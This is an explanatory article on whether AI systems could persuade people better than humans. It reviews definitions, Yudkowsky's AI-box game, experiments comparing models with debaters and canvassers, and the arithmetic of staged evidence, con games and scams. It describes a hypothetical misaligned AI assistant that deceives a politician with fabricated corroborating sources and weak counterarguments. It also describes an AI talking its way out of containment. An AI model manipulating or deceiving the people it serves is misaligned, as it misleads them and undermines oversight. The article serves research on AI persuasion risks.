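# Could an AI system free to act in the world persuade people better than any human can?

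## What is being claimed, and what counts as persuasion?

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than human persuaders can. Writers on AI have disagreed since the early 2000s about whether an AI system could ever have it. The question attracts attention because a system without a body could still do a great deal through the people it convinced. The best-known experiments test AI systems in conversation, where the system can only exchange messages with a person. Some writers think the more serious case is a system that can also spend money, open accounts, publish websites and recruit helpers.

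Suppose someone wants a government minister to stop trusting an adviser of twenty years. A persuader who can only send messages can list the adviser's mistakes, hint at motives and answer every objection for as long as the minister keeps reading. But the minister may soon stop reading messages from a stranger, and one phone call to the adviser may undo a week of argument.

Now suppose the persuader also has money, accounts, websites, helpers and a month. It could have an unknown policy institute publish a report on how badly the adviser's recommendations have turned out. It could arrange for letters from constituents about the issue that the adviser told the minister to ignore. It could hire a freelance researcher, who does not know who is really paying, to ring the office and ask about the adviser's other clients. By the time the persuader's messages raise the matter, the minister has already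 begun to suspect what they say. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* (2026), a forum post about AI in government, describes a similar case in which the AI system is also the politician's own assistant. It has a record of good advice, so the politician has no special reason to doubt this claim more than the others.

### The terms

The minister in this example is the target, the person whose belief or action a persuader wants to change. The month of work is a campaign, a planned series of steps taken over days or months and aimed at one or more targets. The report, the letters and the telephone call are staged evidence, which means documents, sites, people or events that a persuader arranges to lead the target to a false conclusion. If the constituents are invented and have their own accounts and histories, each is a persona. The first version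 of the story is conversation-only persuasion, while the second needs free action, which is the ability to influence a target by using tools, money, accounts, websites and other people as well as words.

A language model by itself only produces text. To act in the world, it needs a scaffold, which is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to plan and act. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, for instance searching the web, sending an email and acting on the reply. How well an AI free to act could persuade people therefore depends partly on its scaffold and on how much money it has.

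Persuasion itself is harder to define. *Change my view* (2026), a philosophy paper, contrasts two traditions. One, which goes back to Aristotle's *Topics*, treats persuasion as reasoned argument that should bring both parties to the correct view. The other, rhetoric, studies how speakers move audiences through credibility and emotion as well as logic. Work on AI leans towards rhetoric. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, describe persuading people as getting them to "do, believe, or say particular things". Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, count any process in which an AI system changes its users' beliefs as AI persuasion. They deliberately leave out intent because a chatbot may convince people of things its designers never planned.

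For comparing AI systems with humans, persuasion is best defined as getting a person to believe or do something by influencing their judgement, whether honestly or dishonestly. This definition falls between those of scholars who count force and threats as persuasion and those who count only reasoned argument. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) also take a middle position in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, reserving the word for influence that a person can, at least in theory, resist. They distinguish rational persuasion, which appeals to reasons and evidence, from manipulation, but concede that real conversations usually mix the two.

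Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning. Deception is causing someone to hold a false belief in order to reach a goal. Either can occur without the other, although El-Sayed and colleagues treat deception as a special case of manipulation. Someone may sway the minister through guilt or flattery without creating any false belief, or use staged evidence to mislead the minister even when the minister's reasoning is faultless.

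Coercion, in the same scheme, works through "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of injury. Bribery, the offer of money or another benefit in return for compliance, does not clearly fit the scheme. It resembles persuasion because a person can refuse a bribe, but the bribe gives them no reason to think differently about the issue.

### From talk alone to free action

The oldest version of the claim concerned talk alone. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, was arguing with people who thought a powerful AI would be safe inside sealed hardware with a single channel to its makers. They could not imagine anything it might write that would make them release it. Yudkowsky offered to play the AI while a sceptic played the gatekeeper. The two would type to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper did not release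 him. He ran the game in March for $10 and in July for $20. Both conversations stayed secret, but his refusal to tell anyone "how I did it" implies that he persuaded the gatekeepers to release him.

Under Yudkowsky's protocol, the person playing the AI may promise the gatekeeper anything inside the fiction but may not offer real money or send real thugs, because such "creative solutions" would test something else. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release does not count either, because the gatekeeper has to decide to release the AI.

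The games are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal". A human played the AI, so a win shows at most that one person can persuade another who felt sure of holding out. The gatekeepers also knew that nothing dangerous would get loose. Other people have since repeated the game, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes one such attempt. An undated hobby page, *AI-Box Experiment*, lists three further games by Yudkowsky, of which he won one and lost two. The games probably did more to shape the popular image of a superhuman persuader than to show whether one could exist.

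A 2020 essay on persuasion describes several possible tools: software that analyses audiences, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that advise a human user on what to say to a target. It predicts gradual progress, with defences improving alongside, but says small gains would still matter. A coach that made requests 30 per cent more likely to succeed would be a considerable asset, and it could arrive well before any machine with general human ability.

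Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on 25 October 2023 that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, which does not define superhuman persuasion. By October 2025, accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover, according to the summary of a Conversations with Tyler interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*.

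Two years after Altman's forecast, The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) declared him right. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion*, an essay by the writer of a prediction market's newsletter, says instead that frontier AI "does not currently exhibit superhuman persuasion". The disagreement is partly about what AI systems can do, but a good part of it is about what "superhuman" and "persuasion" mean.

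### Bribes, threats and the budget

Many people who doubt that an AI could be superhumanly persuasive are doubting that it could do this by talking alone. One reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Three AI Pills* (2026) commented that the idea had made no sense to them for a year and a half, because they pictured "normal talking but magically I agree", until a friend pointed out that blackmail, bribery and deception all count. Another reader saw no need for the wider definition, arguing that gifted salespeople, politicians and cult leaders already persuade some people to this degree by talking. Different persuaders succeed with different people, the reader argued, so a system that combined their gifts should succeed with most.

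Under the wide definition, a rich persuader looks like a skilful one. *My Brush with Superhuman Persuasion* describes how its writer invited users of the prediction market to change the writer's mind about a stated intention, and gave way after a month of lobbying that included about $4,000 in pledges to charity. It asks whether the model or the cash is doing the persuading if somebody hands an AI model $10,000 to bribe a person. Blackmail raises the same doubt, because a threat to publish someone's secrets is just as frightening whether a human or a machine makes it.

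The reply is that human persuaders have always used resources too. Lobbyists have expense accounts and fraudsters rent offices. Burtell and Woodside cite the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues, who counted the ability to offer incentives such as money among the things that make a communicator effective. A fair comparison would therefore give both sides the same budget. Mowshowitz defends roughly that version of the claim, in which an advanced AI system competes against any human, "given access to similar tools". He doesn't think the system needs a body, since it could find a person to speak for it, through an earpiece if necessary. If the budgets are equal, any difference in persuasiveness comes from knowing whom to pay, what to build and what to say.

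Comparing an AI system with a human team on equal budgets is complicated because a dollar buys very different amounts of work from a person and from a model. An AI system that only matched the team step for step might still be much cheaper. The newsletter writer suggests measuring persuasion per dollar, but admits that nobody knows what the unit of persuasion would be. A commenter on the essay argues that cost is the whole point, because bribery cannot spread far before the money runs out, while a real super-persuader should be able to sway a substantial fraction of people for under $100 each in computing.

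A workable test is whether the money goes to the target or to someone else. Paying the target to comply secures the act without changing the target's judgement. A minister who is paid to sack the adviser may trust the adviser as much as before. Such bribes, and threats that work only through fear, are not persuasion, although a free AI system could use them and any account of its influence should include them. Money that pays for the website, the letters and the researcher is a resource for persuasion, because the minister must still judge whether to sack the adviser.

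Bribes and threats are sometimes hard to separate from persuasion. They work only if the target believes them, so a bluffed threat is also a deception. Working out which modest offer would tempt a particular person also takes insight into that person.

### Three meanings of "superhuman"

"Superhuman" needs a baseline, and people who use the word have at least three in mind.

The most modest claim is that an AI system can persuade people better than the best individual human persuader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides some experimental support for this in text conversation. It reports effects in percentage points, meaning the shift in average agreement on a 0 to 100 scale compared with a control group. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, labelled those results "superpersuasion". The newsletter writer, whose essay came before Clark's piece, had objected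 to using the word when an AI outperforms ordinary study participants, because by that standard a chess program would be superhuman for beating people picked at random. The writer would keep the word for cases in which a person has firmly decided against doing something and then does it.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, another forum essay, defends comparing AI systems with the best individual persuaders, arguing that greater skill is unnecessary. Lenin and Bonaparte gained control of states, so a system that could match them might do the same by working through several human proxies. This argument assumes that the system is free to act in the world, because it relies on the proxies to carry out most of the plan.

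A stricter standard is the best human team with the same resources. This is the natural comparison once the AI is free to act, since humans who wanted to ruin the adviser's standing would use an intelligence service or a campaign office rather than one gifted talker. Mowshowitz comes closest to arguing that an AI would meet this standard. He expects an advanced system to do considerably better than any human with similar tools, because it would combine the skills of many people and process far more information, much faster. His claim is strictly about single humans, however. A team also combines skills, so that part of his argument is weaker against a team, though the advantage in speed and information remains. Those who doubt that an AI would meet either standard suspect that persuasion has a skill ceiling, a point beyond which more ability brings little or no further success, and that the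 best humans are already near it. Mowshowitz grants that persuasion has limits but denies that humans are close to them.

The strongest reading is that a superhuman persuader could make anyone do anything. Sceptics usually attack this version. The economist Bryan Caplan, for example, is confident that no intelligence could find ten words that would make him kill himself. Few people defend the claim in full, though some have come near. In 2002, Yudkowsky set out to test the claim that a mind beyond the human level could "take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". OpenAI's earlier safety framework reserved the "Critical" level of persuasion for a model that could "convince almost anyone" to act on a belief contrary to their natural interest, as quoted in *OpenAI says its models are more persuasive than 82 percent of Reddit users*. In 2025, *Updating Our Preparedness Framework* moved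 persuasion out of that framework and left it to usage rules and investigations of misuse.

Writers who worry about AI persuasion often reject the strongest version of the claim. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* predicts that AI systems could get most people to do something "slightly crazy", as when a politician drops a loyal adviser, but explicitly does not predict that they could make people believe 1 + 1 = 3. Mowshowitz complains about critics who count persuasion only if it works by text, on everyone, at the first attempt and with no prior contact. Caplan may well be right about his ten words, but that would not affect the comparisons with the best individual and the best team.

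### How far persuasion might go

A writer on the forum LessWrong has divided the possibilities by strength of effect, from weak persuasion to complete control.

| Level | What the persuader can bring about |
|---|---|
| 1. Subhuman | Persuades people of some things, but less well than a reasonably good salesman |
| 2. Ordinary human | Matches a friend or relative who really wants something, or the best car salesman in town |
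| 3. Charismatic leader | Matches the most persuasive people in history, and can win a person's whole life for a cause |
| 4a. Super-personalised or super-numerous leader | Does the same with a great many people at once, in a way that suits each of them |
| 4b. Truly hypnotic | Gets people to do some things they would never normally do, by means that seem incomprehensible |
| 5. Arbitrary behavioural control | Produces any action of which the target's body is capable |

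The author thinks that AI systems have already reached level 1, guesses that 4a is possible and "could be quite scary", and would be surprised by anything above it. Even at 4a, it is unclear how much personal tailoring adds, since people may not differ enough for a thousand approaches to work better than a hundred. On 4b, the author points out that hypnosis seems to need a willing subject. At level 5, a system would have to learn enough about a particular brain through conversation to steer it exactly, and the author would be very surprised if that were possible.

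The scale only partly matches the three meanings of "superhuman". Level 3 corresponds to the best individual and level 5 to making anyone do anything, but no level corresponds to the best team with equal resources, because the author had in mind an AI system with one channel of text or sound. The author compares this system to a brilliant chess program that has to play with half its pieces. Several of the author's doubts about the lower levels come from that handicap. A car salesman can offer a drive in the car, an employer can offer a salary, and the great personality cults had a poster on every street corner, while a system confined to one channel has nothing comparable. A system free to act in the world does not have this handicap, so levels 2 to 4a are easier for it to reach. Money and helpers do much less for levels 4b and 5, where the obstacle is the target's brain.

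## How persuasive are AI systems when they can only talk?

A 2023 review found early AI systems no more persuasive than people on average, and a machine built for debating could not match professional debaters (both cited in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). Language models changed this. In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, from faked moon landings to vaccine plots (summarized by Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*). By 2026 Costello and others had shown that models could also talk people into conspiracy beliefs. Judging whether any of this is superhuman also requires knowing how a skilled person would have done in the model's place.

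### People against models

The experiments that Clark labelled "superpersuasion" make that comparison. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and at three universities ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026. They registered their plans before collecting data. The results cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, all paid participants from an online survey site.

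In the first three experiments, participants rated how much they agreed with one of ten statements about British policy, on a scale from 0 to 100. The site then paired each participant with a human or an AI persuader, without revealing which, and the two typed to each other for up to ten turns. Half of the conversations lasted 14 minutes or more. Participants then rated their agreement again.

Ratings can drift a little whenever people answer the same question twice. A control group therefore chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic, and the researchers counted only the change beyond that group's. For example, if two similar groups both start at an average of 50, and the control group ends at 51 while the other ends at 56, the effect is 5 percentage points. The same average can come from many small shifts or a few large ones, so this doesn't mean that 5 per cent of people changed sides.

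The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, all instructed to argue by giving information. To find skilled human opponents, the researchers held a three-week tournament for 1,154 members of the public and invited the top tenth back. They also recruited competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters voted on which ten policies to argue, had three weeks' notice and did about eight hours of paid research each. The professional canvassers came from a fundraising firm, and half of them had held some 10,000 conversations or more in their careers.

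| Human persuaders | Pay and rewards | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, with £10 extra for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, prizes of up to £1,000, and a bonus per conversation | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, the same prizes, and a bonus per conversation | 8.3 | 4.6 |

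AI also persuaded more of the people who initially disagreed with the statement. Of these, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

The modest meaning of "superhuman" requires a comparison with the best individual, and group averages could hide a few brilliant people, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 humans in the first two experiments. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's. Each estimate is based on few conversations and is pulled towards the average of the person's group, so it may understate an exceptional talent. But without that adjustment, no more humans came out ahead of the AI than chance would produce. This is good evidence that frontier models can beat very capable people at typed argument about policy, but weaker evidence about the best persuaders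 alive, because the researchers did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians.

In the second experiment 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Their messages grew 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more factual claims. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be chance. AI's lead over them was then 4.1 points, down from 6.0. (The earlier figure differs from the 4.6 in the table because it uses only the AI conversations from the debaters' own experiment, while the table pools all three.)

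### Volume of information

The debaters had written replies of 54 words on average and taken about a minute and a half over each. The AI systems produced 294 words in under a second. To find out how much this mattered, the researchers added an AI to the second experiment that was limited to roughly the debaters' message length and speed. It only tied with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points, give or take 1.7.

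The constrained models had all the knowledge that the unconstrained ones had, so knowledge by itself did not give AI its lead. The constraint prevented them from using much of it. An unconstrained AI made about 37 checkable factual claims in a conversation and a constrained one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers detected no difference in persuasive effect between humans and AI. Participants' ratings are consistent with this. The constrained AI scored about 12 points lower for strength of argument and for how much people had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for making them feel understood and for being enjoyable to talk to.

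It is less clear why more claims should persuade people better. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that persuades a particular person. People may also take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing them. This last explanation comes close to manipulation as the word is used here, and the data cannot separate it from the other two. The constraint cut length and speed together, so it is also unclear which mattered more.

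If AI's advantage comes from volume, its lead over the debaters is due more to writing fast than to understanding people. The experiment's rules may also have widened that lead. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. A campaign office with several typists and a library of prepared answers would face neither restriction. The experiments tested AI only against individuals working alone, so it is still unknown whether AI can persuade people better than the best human team, even in conversation.

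### Training, prompts and personal data

A larger set of experiments, which did not compare AI with human persuaders, had already pointed to the importance of information. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults to discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. They measured effects on the same kind of scale. Talking to a model shifted people's views 41 to 52 per cent more than reading a 200-word persuasive message by the same model.

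The researchers found that model size had a fairly small effect on persuasiveness. They estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that they thought were the same size differed by 3.5 points because of post-training, the further training that developers give a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a second model to predict how much each possible reply would change a person's mind, then had the persuader draft at least twelve replies at every turn and send the one with the largest predicted effect. This raised a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, level with one of the GPT-4o versions. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 points. Training models to imitate some 9,000 of the most successful conversations made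 no clear difference to persuasion. The small model's gain probably matters most in practice, because it lets people who cannot afford a large model and don't want a developer's safeguards use a persuader of commercial quality.

Prompts mattered too. Hackenburg and colleagues tried eight, including storytelling. The prompt that told models to concentrate on facts and evidence did best, at 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction, despite their good reputation among psychologists.

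Personalisation added surprisingly little. Models received a participant's starting opinion and the reasons for it in the participant's own words, and in some versions nine facts such as age, gender and party. The average gain was 0.4 points, and no method gained more than 1. This supports the LessWrong writer's suspicion that people may not differ enough for very fine tailoring to help much. However, an assistant with access to years of a minister's correspondence could learn much more than these models were given, such as which colleague the minister trusts or what the minister is ashamed of.

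The best combination of model, prompt and training had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. These are large effects for one conversation, but a system that produces them is still far from being able to persuade anyone of any claim.

### Truth and falsehood

The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, automated checks rated 81 per cent of all claims as accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when the prompt asked for information and 78 per cent when it did not. With the most persuasive combinations of methods, nearly 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate.

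The falsehoods do not seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to use invented facts, its accuracy fell a little further and its persuasiveness did not rise. Inaccuracy looks more like a by-product of making many claims in a conversation. Participants were poor at noticing false claims, though. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had made things up.

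Testing deliberate deception requires a different experiment, in which persuaders are assigned falsehoods to argue for. Liu and colleagues used a quiz of ten questions with two possible answers each, and paid quiz takers for correct answers. Some took the quiz alone, while others chatted during it with either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from late 2024. For each question, the persuader had secret instructions to argue for either the right or the wrong answer, and human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

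| Help received | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the truth | Correct answers when the persuader argued for the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 55% |
| Paid human | 78% | 62% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70 per cent right. Human persuaders raised or lowered that score by about 8 points, while Claude raised it by 12 and lowered it by 15. Claude's advantage over humans was larger when it was misleading people, but even then most of their answers were right.

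Not every model has shown this advantage. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant lead over the same human persuaders overall, although it was better at promoting wrong answers. This comparison is less rigorous because the human results came from the first study, so participants were not randomly assigned to the model or a human.

Liu and colleagues suspected that Claude's confident tone helped, because its heavier use of words such as "completely" and "totally" was associated with greater success. The later experiments with debaters do not support this. The AI systems in those experiments used fewer such words than the humans did, and their lead remained after accounting for tone. Tone may matter more for a quiz question, where a persuader can do little beyond asserting an answer, than for policy, where a persuader can supply dozens of facts.

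### From opinions to donations

Because people can agree with an argument and still do nothing about it, the fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured donations. The persuaders were Claude Opus 4.6 and eighteen canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. Each chatted with participants, who could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

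Compared with a neutral chat, talking to a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and talking to the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The paper's current abstract says that AI was "more than 3x" as effective, while reports of the first version in June 2026 said nearly three times. Neither ratio is very reliable, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anything from 1.5 to 11.6 pence, and the ratio varies widely across that range. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is much more reliable. AI slightly raised the share of people who gave anything, but more of its advantage came from donors giving larger amounts.

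There is evidence against the volume of information being the explanation this time. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) compared five models in three kinds of conversation and found that the versions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most. In a second study, giving people information about an issue was among the best ways to change their opinion of it but the least effective way to get them to sign a petition. For the charity experiment, the researchers had chosen concrete facts about what a donation achieves, a narrower kind of information that had worked for action before. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the researchers asked about, including emotion and making a plan to give, but this may only mean that people who felt convinced gave high marks for everything.

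The large experiments on political opinion are an unreliable guide to how well an AI system could get people to act. A method that shifts someone's stated opinion by 15 points might not change what they do.

### Voice, repeated contact and fading effects

Most of this research used text, which removes whatever a human's voice and presence would add, but studies of spoken conversation are starting to appear. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in Britain either talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for around ten minutes or, as a control, record their own views. When the model was instructed to hold that feminism has not gone far enough, opinions moved towards that view by nearly 1 point on a scale from 0 to 10. When it was instructed to hold that feminism has gone too far, they moved the other way by about 0.4 points. With no assigned position, the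 model moved people about 0.4 points towards "not far enough", which suggests that it had a leaning of its own.

These shifts occurred although nobody had told the model to persuade. The experiment had no human persuaders and no text version, so it cannot show whether speech makes AI more persuasive or helps humans catch up. The model validated people and avoided challenging them in nearly every conversation. People rated it as more persuasive when it did this, but their opinions had not moved further, so a person's sense of having been persuaded is a poor measure of persuasion.

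A campaign would involve many conversations over weeks, and the quiz gives a small hint of what might go wrong for a dishonest persuader. Claude began about 13 points ahead of the humans at getting people to follow its advice, then lost about a point with each question. The decline came mainly on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer. After people had seen through one such attempt, the share of its later advice that they followed dropped from 73 to 60 per cent. There was no such drop for human persuaders. Liu and colleagues suggest that people learned to discount the model's arguments, possibly because its style had become recognisable. The result counts against the idea that an AI's influence over someone must grow with contact, though the quiz was only ten questions in one sitting, each with a new persuasion attempt and a checkable answer, and so differs from a longer relationship.

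*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) examines longer contact. In it, 770 Italian adults discussed one topic with the same model once a week for four weeks, and after every session they reported how far their opinion had changed. The models were instructed to point out fallacies and keep to the subject, and no humans competed with them, so the data are better suited to studying how influence develops than to comparing AI and human persuaders. The data also show how hard it is to keep strangers talking, since only 814 of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions.

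The effects of these conversations appear to fade over several months. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 paper, includes a follow-up after about two weeks, but only 47 participants returned. Hackenburg and colleagues found that around 40 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In September 2026, the researchers behind the debater experiments ran the longest follow-up, surveying 2,782 people five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

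The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance, and many participants did not return. Taken at face value, it shows that AI kept a lead of 1.5 points, which is so small that a single conversation would rarely matter months later. That matters little to a persuader who needs a decision within days, but one who needs a lasting change of loyalty would have to talk to the person repeatedly. No persuader in these experiments had to get someone who was free to refuse to agree to a second conversation.

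### Costs, refusals and relationships

The requests in these experiments were small. Participants moved a slider, picked a quiz answer or gave away part of a pound. The quiz comes closest to testing whether people can be persuaded against their own interests, because a wrong answer cost them money, and most people resisted. None of the experiments involved asking anyone to quit a job, break a rule or harm somebody. Ethics committees would rightly object to such requests, so this kind of study may never provide direct evidence on them, and conclusions about serious sacrifices have to rest on other evidence.

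The participants also had not resolved to resist persuasion, as Yudkowsky's gatekeepers had. Many disagreed with the statement at the start, and AI's lead over humans was larger among people who agreed less, but disagreeing with a policy is a much weaker form of resistance than the gatekeepers' resolve. The participants had also signed up for the survey and were being paid for their time. A determined target can close the window or stop reading after two lines, which leaves a persuader whose advantage lies in the number of facts it can supply with little chance to use them.

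The persuaders and their targets were strangers as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* notes that messages between people who know each other can be unusually effective, and that AI's advantage may not hold against someone the target already trusts. In the example of the minister, this would favour the adviser of twenty years, but also an AI that was already the minister's assistant. No experiment described here tested a human or an AI persuader whom the target already knew and trusted.

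All of these persuaders, human and AI, could only use the chat. They could tell a participant that an expert supported their case, but they could not have the expert call. The humans could not bring in a colleague, and the AI could not set up a website for the participant to find. More freedom to act might widen AI's lead, since AI could quickly prepare a lot of material at once. It might also narrow the lead, because much of what a human team does well, such as judging whom to approach and when, cannot be done in a typed chat.

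## What can a staged situation achieve that argument cannot?

Staging a situation changes the evidence a person has, while an argument can change only how they interpret it. The minister can think over an argument against the adviser and disagree. But once the report, the letters and the researcher's telephone call have arrived, the minister has new evidence that would count against the adviser if it were genuine. Careful reasoning may then make the minister more likely to be misled, because a careful person gives more weight to independent confirmation than a careless one does.

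### Five sources with one author

Suppose the minister initially thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the adviser is disloyal, which is odds of 1 to 99. Five seemingly unconnected sources then confirm the disloyalty. Each had an 80 per cent chance of doing so if the claim is true and a 20 per cent chance if it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, each source multiplies the odds by the ratio of those two chances, which is 4. Five sources multiply the odds by 1,024, which makes them 1,024 to 99, so the minister should now be about 91 per cent sure that the adviser is disloyal.

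Multiplying like this is correct only if the sources are independent. Suppose the minister allows a 5 per cent chance, whether or not the adviser is disloyal, that one author made all five sources, and assumes that such an author would make them all point to disloyalty. The chance of seeing five confirmations is then 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.8⁵, or about 0.361, if the adviser is disloyal, and 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵, or about 0.050, if the adviser is loyal. The confirmations are therefore only about 7 times as likely if the adviser is disloyal. The minister should be about 7 per cent sure that the adviser is disloyal and about 94 per cent sure that somebody has staged the evidence.

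Much smaller doubts also have a large effect.

| Chance the minister gives to a single author | Belief in disloyalty after five confirmations |
|---|---|
| 0 | 91% |
| 0.1% | 72% |
| 0.3% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 7% |

A persuader cannot overcome the 5 per cent doubt by adding sources. Ten unanimous sources of the same quality would leave the minister's belief at about 3 per cent, lower than five would, because ten honest but fallible sources rarely all agree. Staging therefore works only if the target does not consider it or thinks it very unlikely.

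People have a good reason not to consider it, because anyone who treated every surprise this way would seldom learn anything surprising. If the adviser were disloyal and five honest people had said so, the same 5 per cent doubt would still limit the minister's belief to 7 per cent. In *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, the politician has six corroborating sources that all trace back to one AI system, and never thinks to look for the connection. The politician asks the system for evidence on the other side, but it supplies the weakest counterarguments available. The story is invented, so it can show how a sensible person might be fooled but not how often this would happen.

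The essay also suggests that a persuader may not need to lie much, because it can highlight some evidence and leave out the rest. In the example, if 25 honest sources each have a 20 per cent chance of wrongly confirming the adviser's disloyalty, about five will. A persuader who shows the minister only those five has not forged any evidence, but the minister's calculation goes just as wrong.

### The long con

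Professional swindlers exploited this long ago. The linguist David Maurer interviewed American confidence men and described their methods in *The Big Con* (1940). In one scheme, a swindler befriended a wealthy traveller and introduced him to a partner, who claimed that a contact in the telegraph business could hold back racing results long enough for them to bet on horses that had already won. They took the traveller to a betting shop full of cash, where all the clerks and customers were working for the swindlers. He won some small bets, went home to fetch a much larger sum, and lost it through what looked like a misunderstanding about how to place the bet.

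Hardly any argument would convince a businessman to hand his savings to people he had just met. But he could see the betting shop for himself, and his early winnings seemed to confirm that the scheme worked. Because he thought he was cheating a bookmaker, he also had a reason not to ask for advice beforehand or go to the police afterwards.

Such a con took days or weeks and needed at least two skilled swindlers, a rented room and a cast of helpers. The swindlers looked for travellers who had money and were willing to make more dishonestly, and they could drop anyone who hesitated. Nobody knows what share of the people they approached lost money. Most of what is known comes from the swindlers, who had good reason to remember their successes.

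### Fake trading sites

Many investment scams today use a website in place of the betting shop. A scammer starts a friendship or romance online, often with a message that seems to have gone to the wrong number, and some weeks later mentions a profitable investment. The scammers control the trading site and make up the profits it shows. Victims can often withdraw a small amount at first. When they try to withdraw a large balance, the scammers demand a payment for a tax or fee, then another, and never send the money.

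Withdrawing a little money before investing more is a sensible precaution, but it fails here because the scammers being tested decide whether the withdrawal goes through, and they will gladly pay out a small sum to gain a large one.

These scams don't need a physical setting, but somebody has to write to each victim every day for weeks. In 2023 the United Nations human rights office cited estimates that criminal groups might be forcing about 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia to carry out online scams. Those figures include other kinds of online fraud, but they give an idea of how much labour constant attention takes. Scammers contact huge numbers of people and concentrate on those who reply, so the victims largely select themselves. The success rate per person contacted is unknown and probably tiny.

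### The Mr Big operations

When Canadian police suspect someone of a serious crime, usually murder, but cannot prove it, they sometimes invent a criminal gang and recruit the suspect into it. The press calls this "Mr Big", after the gang's imaginary boss. Courts have examined this staged deception far more closely than any swindle. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the federal force, have used it since the late 1980s. B.C. RCMP's *Undercover Operations* reports more than 350 uses by 2008.

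In *Hart Failure*, Lutes describes how an operation usually goes. An officer meets the suspect in what looks like a chance encounter. One suspect won a trip to a hockey game in a contest that the police had invented, and the other winners were undercover officers. The suspect's new friends offer him small paid jobs, which gradually begin to look criminal, and his pay and standing rise over several months. He may witness a fake kidnapping or execution. Finally he meets Mr Big, who says a corrupt policeman has told him that the suspect is under investigation for murder. Mr Big offers to have a dying relative take the blame if the suspect explains exactly how he did it. Soon after he confesses, the police arrest him.

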